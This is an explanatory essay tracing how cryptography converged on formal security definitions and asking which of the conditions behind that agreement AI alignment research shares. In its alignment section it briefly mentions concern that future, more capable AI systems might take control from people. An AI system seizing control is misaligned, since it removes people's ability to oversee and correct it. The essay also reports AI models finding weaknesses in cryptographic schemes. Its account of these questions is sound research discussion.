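# The institutional and social conditions behind cryptography's agreed security definitions, and which of them AI alignment research has

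## What a security definition is and when cryptographers agreed on theirs

Cryptography designs and studies methods for protecting information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. For most of its history, cryptographers had no agreed account of what protection meant. Between about 1982 and the early 2000s they developed one in the form of security definitions, which state mathematically what kind of object a scheme is, what an attacker may do to it, and when the attacker has won. A large share of the field's papers now start from such a definition and prove that a new scheme meets it. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, has no counterpart to these definitions, though some of its researchers and funders hope to find one.

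### Schemes that stood until someone broke them

Inventing a cipher has always been easy, but judging its security is hard. Mathematicians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often argued that a cipher was secure because it had many possible keys, as Diffie and Hellman recount in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). But a cipher with many keys can still be weak. One that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet it can be broken by counting how often each letter appears, because some letters are much more common than others (e makes up roughly 13 per cent of English text). After enough failures of this sort, cryptographers stopped trusting mathematical arguments and trusted a system only once skilled people had tried and failed to break it.

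Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis, whose papers supplied several of the later definitions, describes the routine in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) as recognising a problem, devising a scheme, waiting for attacks, revising, and trying again. A scheme with no known attack might be sound, or it might have attracted little attention. *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, points out that the attack could also come after people had begun to depend on the scheme.

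People also hadn't settled whether breaking a cipher meant recovering the whole message or just learning something about it, such as that it was an order to sell. Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, remarks in Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable* that in 2,000 years nobody had seriously asked. That is a little unfair to Claude Shannon, who proved in 1949 that the one-time pad gives "perfect secrecy", meaning that the encrypted text carries no information about the message, however much computing power the attacker has. But the pad needs a random key as long as the message, which rules it out for most uses.

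In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley, reversed the usual order of work by defining security before presenting a scheme. Their definition, in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982), concerns yes-or-no facts about a message. If such a fact holds with probability p, where p is at least one half, someone who never sees the ciphertext (the encrypted message) can always answer yes and be right with probability p. An adversary is an attacker modelled as an algorithm with stated powers and limits. It has an ε advantage if the ciphertext lets it answer correctly with probability greater than p + ε. A scheme is ε-secure if no adversary with feasible computing power has that advantage for any easily computed fact. Goldwasser and Micali then gave a scheme and proved that it meets this definition as long as an old problem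 in number theory is hard.

Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, calls this sequence of definition, scheme and proof "provable security" and dates cryptography's beginning as a science to its appearance, though he admits in a footnote that the real history is messier. Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, were doing the same at nearly the same time for another problem, defining what it means to generate bits that look random. Their definition is the easiest example of how a security definition works.

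### The parts of a definition

Encryption uses many random bits, and true randomness is scarce, so designers stretch a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string. A pseudorandom generator is a function G that takes a seed of n bits and returns N bits, with N larger than n. This definition specifies only the syntax, not the quality of the output, so a function that returns 200 zeros for every 100-bit seed counts as a pseudorandom generator. Rogaway defends this oddity on the grounds that nobody can state what an object is supposed to do before stating what it is.

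Quality enters through a security game, an imagined contest whose rules express the definition. The adversary here is a distinguisher D, an algorithm with a button to press. Each press returns a string of N bits. In the generator game, every press draws a fresh random seed s and returns G(s). In the random game, every press returns N fresh coin flips. D does not know which game it is in. It presses as often as it likes and then outputs 1 if it judges that it is in the generator game and 0 if not. Its advantage is

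Adv(D, G) = Pr[D outputs 1 in the generator game] − Pr[D outputs 1 in the random game].

An advantage near 1 means that D tells the games apart almost perfectly, and an advantage of 0 means that it does no better than guessing. If the advantage is negative, reversing D's answers makes it positive.

A generator that always returns 200 zeros is insecure. D can press the button once and output 1 if it gets 200 zeros, and 0 otherwise. In the generator game it always outputs 1. In the random game it outputs 1 only if 200 coin flips all come up zero, which has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost 1. A less obvious failure is a generator that returns its 100-bit seed twice. Each half is perfectly random on its own, but a distinguisher that compares the halves has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

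A distinguisher with unlimited time can break any generator. D could compute G(s) for every one of the 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and check whether the string it received is on the list. At a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take about 40,000 years. A usable definition therefore has to limit the adversary's resources, and cryptographers do this in one of two ways. Under asymptotic security, as the seed gets longer, the advantage of every polynomial-time adversary must shrink towards zero faster than any inverse polynomial. Under concrete security, the sizes are fixed, the definition gives an explicit bound on the advantage for a stated amount of effort, and the user decides whether that bound is good enough.

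The distinguisher in this example can only press a button. For other objects, the adversary model, which lists what the adversary may see, ask for and control, is longer. Anyone attacking a public-key scheme can encrypt messages of their own choosing, which is a chosen-plaintext attack. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can also have ciphertexts decrypted, apart from the one it is trying to read. ElGamal, a widely used public-key scheme, meets the Goldwasser–Micali goal under a standard assumption if the adversary is limited to chosen plaintexts, but that guarantee doesn't cover adversaries with more power. Whether ElGamal is secure therefore depends on the adversary model.

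### What a reduction proves

Cryptographers can almost never prove outright that a scheme resists every feasible attack, so they prove that it does if an underlying assumption holds. They do this with a reduction, which turns any successful attack on the scheme into a successful attack on the assumption.

The generator serves again as an example. Two people share a secret 100-bit seed s and want to send one 200-bit message. The sender computes G(s) and flips each bit of the message wherever G(s) has a 1. The receiver computes the same string and flips the bits back. Suppose somebody builds an adversary A that picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them (chosen by coin toss), and names the right one 60 per cent of the time. From A one can build a distinguisher D against the generator:

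1. D presses its button and receives a string Y.
2. D tosses a coin to choose one of A's two messages, flips that message's bits wherever Y has a 1, and gives the result to A.
3. D outputs 1 if A names the right message, and 0 otherwise.

In the generator game, A attacks the real encryption and is right 60 per cent of the time, so D outputs 1 with probability 0.6. In the random game, Y is a one-time pad and the ciphertext contains no information about the message, so A is right half the time and D outputs 1 with probability 0.5. D's advantage is therefore 0.1, and D takes hardly more work to run than A. So if no feasible distinguisher gets an advantage of 0.1 against G, no feasible adversary can be right 60 per cent of the time against the encryption.

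The proof applies only if the generator is pseudorandom. If the generator outputs all zeros, the sender flips no bits and sends the message unencrypted. The reduction is still correct, but its premise is false. A proof of this kind replaces trust in a new scheme with trust in an assumption that many people have tried and failed to disprove. It covers only the attacks in the adversary model, so a device that leaks its key through its power consumption, or draws its random bits from a poor source, can be broken even though the theorem is true.

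### The dates

Over about twenty years cryptographers extended this method from encryption to most of the field's other main tasks.

| Year | Subject | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Public-key encryption | The idea of a published key for encrypting and a secret one for decrypting; a goal, with no full security definition yet |
| 1982 | Encryption | The ciphertext gives a feasible adversary no useful help in guessing any easily computed fact about the message |
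| 1984 | Digital signatures | An adversary that obtains signatures on messages of its choice still cannot forge one on a new message |
| 1985 | Zero knowledge | A proof from which the verifier learns nothing it could not have computed alone, except that the claim is true |
| 1990–91 | Chosen-ciphertext security | Encryption stays private even if the adversary can have other ciphertexts decrypted |
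| 1993 | Key exchange | Two parties obtain a session key that looks random to an adversary in control of all their messages |
| 1997 | Shared-key encryption | The 1982 idea, adapted to parties who hold the same secret key |
| 2000 | Authenticated encryption | Shared-key encryption that both hides a message and reveals tampering |
| 2001 | General protocol frameworks | A protocol for any task is secure if it is at least as secure as an ideal version of that task |

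The dates from 1982 on are those of the first conference papers. The journal version of the encryption paper followed in 1984 and that of the zero-knowledge paper in 1989, and retrospective accounts sometimes give different dates (*Proofs Probable* puts the encryption paper in 1983). A definition's first publication also doesn't show that cryptographers had agreed on it. Oded Goldreich, a cryptographer at the Weizmann Institute, recalls in his *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* (2019) that most researchers failed to understand the zero-knowledge paper for three years. He also recalls that the conference that finally accepted it put it in a session on formal verification, apparently because the programme committee had not understood it either.

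### How to tell that a field has converged

Agreement therefore has to be tested separately. Researchers have converged on a definition when most of them use it, cite it and judge new work by it. Rogaway measures a definition's worth mainly by how many people and papers use it, and whether they say anything interesting with it. His model example, from outside cryptography, is NP-completeness, a definition from about 1971 that identifies the hardest problems in a large class. By 1995 it was appearing in more than 6,000 papers a year.

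For cryptography he offers a rougher number. In 2004 he estimated that roughly half the papers at the top conferences were provable-security papers. He gave about the same figure for the field as a whole in 2012, and again in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016). These are the estimates of one prominent researcher in provable security, and he reports no tally. They also measure how far the approach has spread, not how far cryptographers agreed on any particular definition, since each group could have used its own.

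The treatment of rival definitions is better evidence that this did not happen. By the late 1990s, public-key encryption had several competing definitions of security. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) compared six, formed by pairing each of two goals, privacy and non-malleability (roughly, that nobody can turn a ciphertext into the ciphertext of a related message), with each of three kinds of attack. For every pair of definitions, they proved either that any scheme meeting one must meet the other, or that some scheme meets one and fails the other. Researchers could then choose a definition knowing which of the others it did and did not guarantee.

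Textbooks and standards are signs of agreement that take longer to appear and are harder to fake. Goldreich's two-volume *Foundations of Cryptography* came out in 2001 and 2004. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, permits only authenticated encryption. According to the Computing Community Consortium, when Goldwasser and Micali won the 2012 Turing Award, Vint Cerf, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that the encryption in browsers met their notions of security. Perhaps the most telling sign is that cryptanalysts, who break ciphers, adopted the theorists' standard. Rogaway reports that they no longer regard recovering the key as the only convincing attack on a block cipher (a keyed scrambling of fixed-length blocks of bits) and also accept distinguishing the cipher from a random permutation.

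The agreement was not universal. According to Rogaway, provable security dominates far less in Europe than in the United States. The agreed definitions also kept changing. The 1997 definition of shared-key encryption covered only privacy, but users kept assuming that encryption also detected tampering, and authenticated encryption has since displaced that definition.

### Alignment, and the question cryptography raises for it

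Most short descriptions of alignment sound alike. The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, wants powerful AI systems that "reliably act as we intend them to". More detailed definitions differ. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) ask of any definition what object researchers want to align and what properties it must have. These questions correspond to the syntax and the goal of a cryptographic security definition. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński find three incompatible sets of answers in current use. Some researchers mean that a model's measurable behaviour should match its developers' intentions. Others mean that a deployed system, considered in its social setting, should not make harmful trends worse. A third group is concerned with what future, far more capable systems will optimise for, and whether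 those systems will take control from people. These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing a model's false statements limits misinformation, but to somebody worried about takeover it may only make a dangerous system more competent.

Researchers often call such a field preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that people in the field do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. The research group Dovetail writes in *Pre-paradigmatic* that alignment researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories or methods, but do roughly agree on the cluster of problems that a paradigm would have to address. Cryptography was arguably in a similar position before 1982. Privacy and signatures were recognised goals, but neither had a definition.

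That resemblance is part of the comparison's appeal. In its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute hopes that some intuitive concepts in AI security, once formalised, will make intractable problems approachable, as entropy did for information theory. Villa and colleagues (2026) have begun to apply cryptography's formalism directly to AI in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*.

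Besides a formalism, cryptographers had complexity theory to write definitions in and a culture that gave credit for breaking things. Their community was small and shared meetings, teaching and rules for proofs. They won the right to publish openly despite government resistance, companies needed what they made, and public competitions tested it. Alignment researchers have some of these conditions and lack others. How long they should expect to wait for definitions of their own depends partly on how far these conditions produced the agreement in cryptography rather than merely accompanying it.

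## Complexity theory and the explicit adversary

Shannon's perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. A definition that allows shorter keys has to limit the attacker's computation, and before the mid-1960s nobody had a general way to do that. Complexity theory is the study of how much computation problems require. *On the growth of cryptography*, a lecture by Ronald Rivest (2026), a co-inventor of the public-key scheme RSA, dates the field to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which Manuel Blum, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp expanded. The field was therefore eleven years old when Diffie and Hellman predicted in 1976 that theory would turn "this ancient art into a science". Blum and Karp later supervised Goldwasser and Micali's work on encryption.

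### Feasible computation, reductions and one-way functions

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length n of its input. They call it efficient, or polynomial-time, if the time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. For a 100-bit input, n³ is a million steps, while trying every 100-bit string takes about 10³⁰. The definition is crude, since an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though nobody could run it. But it suits proofs, because a polynomial-time algorithm that uses another as a subroutine is still polynomial-time. So if a cryptographer can use an efficient attack on a scheme to build an attack on an assumption, the new attack is efficient too.

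P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check. Finding a cipher's key is typically an NP problem, since anyone who guesses the key can test it on a known message. In the early 1970s Cook and Karp identified NP-complete problems, which are problems in NP that every other NP problem can be efficiently translated into, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. This led theorists to show that a new problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. Goldwasser and Micali adopted this method in 1982, when they wrote that proving a problem hard meant showing it equivalent to one of a few old problems in number theory.

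NP-completeness turned out to be the wrong kind of hardness for cryptography because it concerns the worst case. A problem can have some very hard instances while most are easy, but a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find. Ralph Merkle and Hellman had built a public-key scheme on the knapsack problem (finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total), which is NP-complete in general. Adi Shamir broke the scheme by exploiting a hidden structure in the instances used as keys.

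One-way functions come closer to what cryptography needs. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute, but any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. A trapdoor function is a one-way function that can be inverted with a secret, such as an RSA private key.

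### The adversary as any efficient algorithm

A trapdoor function is not by itself a secure encryption scheme. Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), the journal version of their 1982 paper, points out that a function can be hard to invert on random inputs but easy to invert on English sentences. It can also hide its input as a whole while revealing half the bits. The 1982 version compares this to covering your face with a handkerchief: your mother would still recognise you, and your height and hair colour would still show.

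They also give a mathematical example. For a large prime p and a suitable number g, finding x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by p seems to be hard, but anyone can find the last bit of x. The exponent x is even exactly when the remainder is a square modulo p, and there is a fast test for squares when the modulus is prime. Another problem is that RSA in its original form always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is "sell" can encrypt "sell" with the public key and compare the two ciphertexts.

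Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 definition explicitly models the attacker as a pair of algorithms. The message-finder receives the public key and looks for two messages whose encryptions might be distinguishable. The line-tapper receives an encryption of one of them and tries to tell which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient pair does noticeably better than guessing. The definition doesn't restrict how the two algorithms work, so they may use methods that nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and Micali also proved that a scheme meeting this definition hides every function of the message, whereas their 1982 definition covered only easily computed yes-or-no facts about it.

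They modelled the attacker as a circuit whose size can grow with the key, rather than as a single fixed program, for a practical reason. A theorem about fixed programs could promise that every program fails once keys are long enough, but the length required could differ from program to program. Since the user publishes a key before the eavesdropper chooses a program, the user wouldn't know what length to pick.

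"Efficient" and "noticeably better" are measured against the security parameter n, usually the length of the key. In the definition Rogaway gives, an advantage ε(n) is negligible if, for every c > 0, ε(n) is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible because it is below 1/n¹⁰ from n = 59 onwards and eventually falls below every other inverse power of n, but 1/n¹⁰ itself is not negligible. This definition suits polynomial-time attackers because repeating an attack n⁵ times multiplies the chance of success by at most n⁵, and a negligible chance multiplied by n⁵ is still negligible.

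### Encrypting one bit with quadratic residues

To meet their definition, Goldwasser and Micali needed a type of yes-or-no question for which anyone could produce random instances with a known answer, but nobody else could answer those instances better than by guessing. A random "yes" instance could then stand for 0 and a random "no" instance for 1.

They chose quadratic residuosity. A number is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder when some square x² is divided by N, where x shares no factor with N. When N is 21, twelve smaller numbers share no factor with it, and only 1, 4 and 16 are residues. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol, which doesn't require the factors of N, rules out 2, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 19, but it can't separate 1, 4 and 16 from 5, 17 and 20. Someone who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can separate them easily, because a number is a square modulo 21 exactly when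 it is a square modulo both 3 and 7. When N is the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published an efficient way to separate the two groups without the factors.

Gauss discussed the problem in 1801. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a talk about this period, Goldwasser recalls asking the Berkeley number theorist Derrick Lehmer what he would do with such a number. Lehmer answered that he was not a gambling man and wouldn't guess, unless the number was a small perfect square.

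In the scheme, the receiver picks two large primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N together with a non-square y that the Jacobi symbol doesn't rule out as a square. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod N. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends yx² mod N. With N = 21, y = 5 and x = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 20. With x = 4 they become 16 and 17, so the same bit has many encryptions. To decrypt, the receiver uses the secret primes to check whether the number is a square. Squares not divisible by 7 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 modulo 7, and 20 leaves 6, so 20 stands for a 1. Goldwasser and Micali proved that publishing a randomly chosen y does not make it easier to tell squares from non-squares.

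### From average cases to every case

Lehmer's reluctance to guess was some evidence that the problem is hard. But an eavesdropper who recognised squares 51 per cent of the time would learn something from each encrypted bit. Goldwasser and Micali ruled this out using a property now called random self-reducibility, which means that a method that solves average cases can be used to solve every case with the same modulus.

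Suppose a solver correctly classifies 51 per cent of the candidates (the numbers that the Jacobi symbol leaves open) as squares or non-squares, but nobody knows which 51 per cent. To classify a particular candidate q, one can disguise it by multiplying it by a random square. The product is a random square if q is a square, and a random non-square among the candidates if it isn't. The solver's chance of error therefore doesn't depend on which square or non-square q is, and one can repeat the disguise with a new random square as often as one likes.

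A majority vote of the solver's answers won't work, because the solver may favour one answer. It might answer "square" for 71 per cent of squares and for 69 per cent of non-squares, which makes it right 51 per cent of the time. Squares are easy to make, so the procedure gives the solver a million random squares and records how often it answers "square", then does the same with a million disguised copies of q. With that many trials, each measured frequency is within half a percentage point of its true value with probability at least 99 per cent. If the two frequencies are less than one point apart, the procedure concludes that q is a square, and otherwise that it is not. This conclusion is right at least 98 per cent of the time, and more trials make it as reliable as anyone wants.

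For a given modulus, then, the problem is either hard for almost all inputs or easy for all of them. The argument does not carry over from one modulus to another, so Goldwasser and Micali had to assume separately that no polynomial-size circuit solves the problem for more than a negligible fraction of moduli. Goldwasser lists the step from average to worst moduli as an open problem. She notes that Miklós Ajtai later found a stronger connection for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), where an algorithm that solved random instances would also solve the worst ones.

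The security proof for whole messages uses the attacker as a component, relying only on its answers and not on how it produces them. Suppose a line-tapper can tell apart the encryptions of two 1,000-bit messages with an advantage of 0.1. If we change one message into the other a bit at a time, the line-tapper's behaviour shifts by 0.1 over at most 1,000 steps, so it shifts by at least 0.0001 at some step. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. If we then put an unknown number in that position, the line-tapper's output gives a slightly better than random guess about whether the number is a square. Self-reducibility turns this edge into near certainty.

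### Five possible worlds

All this depends on quadratic residuosity being hard, which Goldwasser and Micali could not prove. In 1984 they acknowledged that complexity theorists had not shown that any natural NP-complete problem needs more than linear time. Proving a scheme like theirs secure without an unproven assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP. Kabanets and Andrews explain why in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2011). Inverting an efficient function means finding an input that gives a particular output, and any candidate input is easy to check. If P = NP, finding such an input is always easy too, so one-way functions do not exist.

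P ≠ NP is necessary for cryptography but would not be sufficient. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds that might be ours. Impagliazzo imagined a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with a problem Gauss can't solve.

| World | What is true there | The teacher and Gauss | Cryptography with short keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful | Gauss solves any problem whose answer the teacher can check | None |
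| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but they are hard to find | Finding a hard problem takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss | None |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but one-way functions do not exist | The teacher can defeat Gauss but can't show the class the answer | None |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | The teacher defeats Gauss and then shows the answer | Shared-key encryption and signatures |
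| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | The teacher and another pupil agree on a secret aloud, in front of Gauss | Nearly everything in use |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out at most Algorithmica, one of the three worlds without cryptography. Hardness alone is not enough for cryptographers, who need hard problems that come with a known solution. Pessiland has plenty of hard problems but none of that kind, and *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, ranks it as the worst of the five.

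### The cost of asymptotic definitions

Polynomial time and negligible advantage describe what happens as n grows. DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s, has a fixed size, with a 56-bit key. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes a constant number of steps, which is trivial in asymptotic terms, however long it takes on a real machine. The early definitions therefore could not distinguish a good fixed-size cipher from a bad one. The early schemes were also slow and produced long ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts each bit of the message as a number as long as N, or about 2,000 bits at the key sizes now common for RSA.

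Rogaway argues that the asymptotic language and the inefficiency together alienated practitioners. Theorists and practitioners went to separate conferences, he writes, and neither group thought the other had much to say. He traces the asymptotic language to the theorists who began provable security, who were already used to asymptotic notions such as NP-completeness. They wanted to build everything from minimal ingredients, especially one-way functions, which led to complicated constructions. But the language also let them call a scheme simply "secure", which made it easier to see how different goals were related.

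Rogaway has a stake in this argument, since he and Bellare promoted concrete security as the alternative. He concedes that many fields have a gap between theory and practice, and claims only that asymptotics widened cryptography's. He also concedes that an asymptotic proof usually contains a concrete one, which an experienced reader can extract.

### The hardness assumptions in 2026

In April 2025, Computational Complexity's *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* treated it as a mystery that cryptography had stayed secure while new algorithms solved so many other hard problems. AI systems have since found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used cryptography, though the public does not know which cryptography is affected.

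The first notable result came in July 2026, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and not yet in use. Experts had studied HAWK for two years. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that for the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

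On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, which underlie the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. One paper describes a new quantum attack on both standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels, and found no new attack by conventional computers. The other three papers support the security of lattice schemes.

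Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made a more serious announcement in a joint statement. Their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, but both are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography.

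Trust in a hardness assumption rests on failed attacks, but outsiders can't now infer much from the absence of published attacks, because some of the strongest attackers no longer report everything they find. Birch observes that OpenAI's October release of 376 mathematical papers included no cryptography. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that the company's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break encryption.

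If someone has an undisclosed fast way to factor large numbers, they can also solve the quadratic residuosity problem, because anyone who knows the factors of N can recognise squares modulo N. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme would then be insecure by their own definition. The definition itself would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on quadratic residues or any other particular problem. Cryptographers judge ML-KEM by a stronger version of the same definition, assuming that a lattice problem is hard.

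## How breaking schemes earned credit and led to definitions

Goldwasser and Micali wrote their definition in the language of complexity theory, but the question that led to it came from an attack on someone else's scheme. The attack was possible because the designers had published the full scheme, and it was worth the effort because cryptographers admired people who broke schemes.

### Why designers published their schemes

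In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned its design, so that only the key had to be secret. An army can change its keys much faster than it can replace a machine that thousands of soldiers have learned to use. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took this rule for granted in their 1978 paper on RSA, which Rivest reproduces in his lecture. They wrote that everyone can use the same general method because its security rests on the security of the key.

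Academic cryptographers published their designs rather than only assuming that the enemy knew them, so anyone could look for attacks. They needed outsiders to look because inventors are poor judges of their own work. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, says that anyone can invent a system they can't break themselves, so people who vouch for a system should first show what they have broken. This advice fits ciphers best, because failed attacks by skilled people are usually the best available evidence that a cipher is secure. If a scheme has a security proof, readers can check the proof regardless of what its author has broken.

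RSA came out of a small version of this process. Rivest recalls that he and Shamir proposed many methods and that Adleman broke most of them. After settling on one, they offered $100 to the first person to decrypt a message encrypted with a 129-digit product of two primes, and estimated that decrypting it would take 40 quadrillion years. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Adleman in 1982 on the appeal of such prizes: "It's not the money; it's like getting the ear of a bull." Volunteers coordinating over the internet decrypted the message in 1994.

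### Mental poker

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman also designed the scheme whose failure contributed most to security definitions. According to Goldwasser, it began when Robert Floyd at Stanford asked whether two people could play poker over the telephone. Each player needs a hand that the other can't see, and there is no dealer to trust.

In their solution, Alice and Bob agree on a large prime p and a number a to stand for each of the 52 cards. Each player picks a secret exponent e and encrypts a card by computing aᵉ mod p. If both encrypt a card, they can remove the two layers in either order. Bob encrypts the whole deck, shuffles it and sends it to Alice. She picks five encrypted cards and returns them to Bob, who decrypts them to get his hand. She then picks five for herself, adds her layer and sends them to Bob. He removes his layer, which leaves cards that only Alice can read.

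Richard Lipton noticed that this encryption preserves whether a card's number is a quadratic residue. Take p = 7 and e = 5. The quadratic residues modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. The card numbered 2 becomes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 4, another residue. The card numbered 3, a non-residue, becomes 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5, another non-residue. The same holds for the other four possible numbers, as 1, 4, 5 and 6 become 1, 2, 3 and 6.

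The same thing happens for every prime. If a is the square of x, then aᵉ is the square of xᵉ, so residues stay residues. The exponent e has to be odd, because otherwise two different cards could have the same encryption. An odd power of a non-residue is a non-residue, so non-residues stay non-residues too. Since p is prime, anyone can quickly test which group a number belongs to. Alice can therefore sort the encrypted deck into two piles and know which cards are in each. If half the cards are residues, including all four aces, she can double her chance of drawing an ace on her first pick by choosing a residue.

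Alice can cheat at poker without breaking the encryption in the usual sense of the time, since she hasn't found Bob's exponent and may not be able to identify a single card. The players could stop this by choosing 52 numbers that are all residues, but the encryption might still preserve some other property that Alice can test. In Goldwasser's account, Lipton suspected that any encoding of this kind might have such a flaw.

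That left Goldwasser and Micali with the problem of playing mental poker while provably hiding all partial information about the cards. To solve it, they had to work out what partial information was, what hiding it meant, and what would count as a proof. Goldwasser says these questions came up one at a time. They decided to require that no feasible adversary can find two cards whose encryptions it can tell apart. Meeting this requirement also hides whether a card is red or black, high or low, or a residue or non-residue.

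They also built their encryption scheme on residues. The property that leaked information about cards when the modulus was prime could hide a bit when the modulus was a product of two secret primes.

Goldwasser was recalling this decades later, and she mentions that she had read the original mental poker paper only that weekend. But the 1982 paper has "mental poker" in its title, which supports her account of where the question came from.

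### The knapsack prizes

Shamir's break of the Merkle–Hellman knapsack scheme shows what an attacker could gain. The scheme starts with a secret list in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 6 and 13. Finding which of these add up to 16 is easy. The 13 must be included, since the others total only 11, and that leaves 3. To disguise the list, the receiver multiplies each number by 17, keeps the remainder after dividing by 31, and publishes the results, which are 3, 20, 9 and 4.

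A sender encrypts the bits 0101 by adding the second and fourth published numbers, which gives 24. The receiver multiplies 24 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 11 is one more than a multiple of 31. The result, 264, leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 31, and the receiver solves the easy problem for 16. An eavesdropper has to find which published numbers add up to 24. With a hundred numbers, the best general method takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, according to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. He adds that the scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA.

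Merkle was confident enough in his knapsack system to offer $100 to anyone who could break it. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, remembers a note posted on Merkle's office. According to Gina Kolata's report for Science, which dhp (1982) copied to Usenet as *Knapsack Code Broken*, Merkle sent out flyers in 1976. Shamir kept one. When he found an attack in the spring of 1982, he mailed the flyer back to Merkle with a seven-page abstract and received a cheque. Diffie dates Shamir's announcement to March, but Kolata, writing within weeks of the event, dates the discovery of the attack to 20 April.

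The attack exploits the sizes of the secret numbers. Multiplying a published number a by the secret multiplier U (11 in the example) and subtracting the modulus M (31) the right number of times, k, gives a secret number b, so aU − kM = b. Dividing by aM shows that the fractions U/M and k/a differ by only b/(aM). At the recommended sizes, the smallest secret numbers are about 2¹⁰⁰ while a and M are about 2²⁰⁰, so the two fractions agree to about 300 binary places. When the fractions agree this closely for five published numbers at once, usually only one set of values for k is possible. Shamir realised that a recent algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra could find those values in polynomial time. Any U and M that turn the published list back into an easy one will decrypt messages, so the attacker doesn't need the original pair.

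The designers first tried to repair the scheme. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons thought choosing the multiplier and modulus more carefully would be enough, but soon learned that Shamir's approach extended to a much larger class of knapsacks. Hellman advised users to disguise the list several times. At the Crypto '82 conference that summer, Diffie chaired a session in which several speakers presented attacks on knapsacks. Adleman had programmed his attack on an Apple II and had accepted a challenge on the first night. At the end of the session, the computer's answer matched the one from a sealed envelope, and Hellman conceded on behalf of himself and Merkle.

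Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking the version with repeated disguises. Ernie Brickell claimed the money in the summer of 1984, when he announced that he had broken a knapsack with forty layers of disguise and a hundred numbers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The prizes were small, but Shamir, Adleman and Brickell also got conference talks, papers and press coverage.

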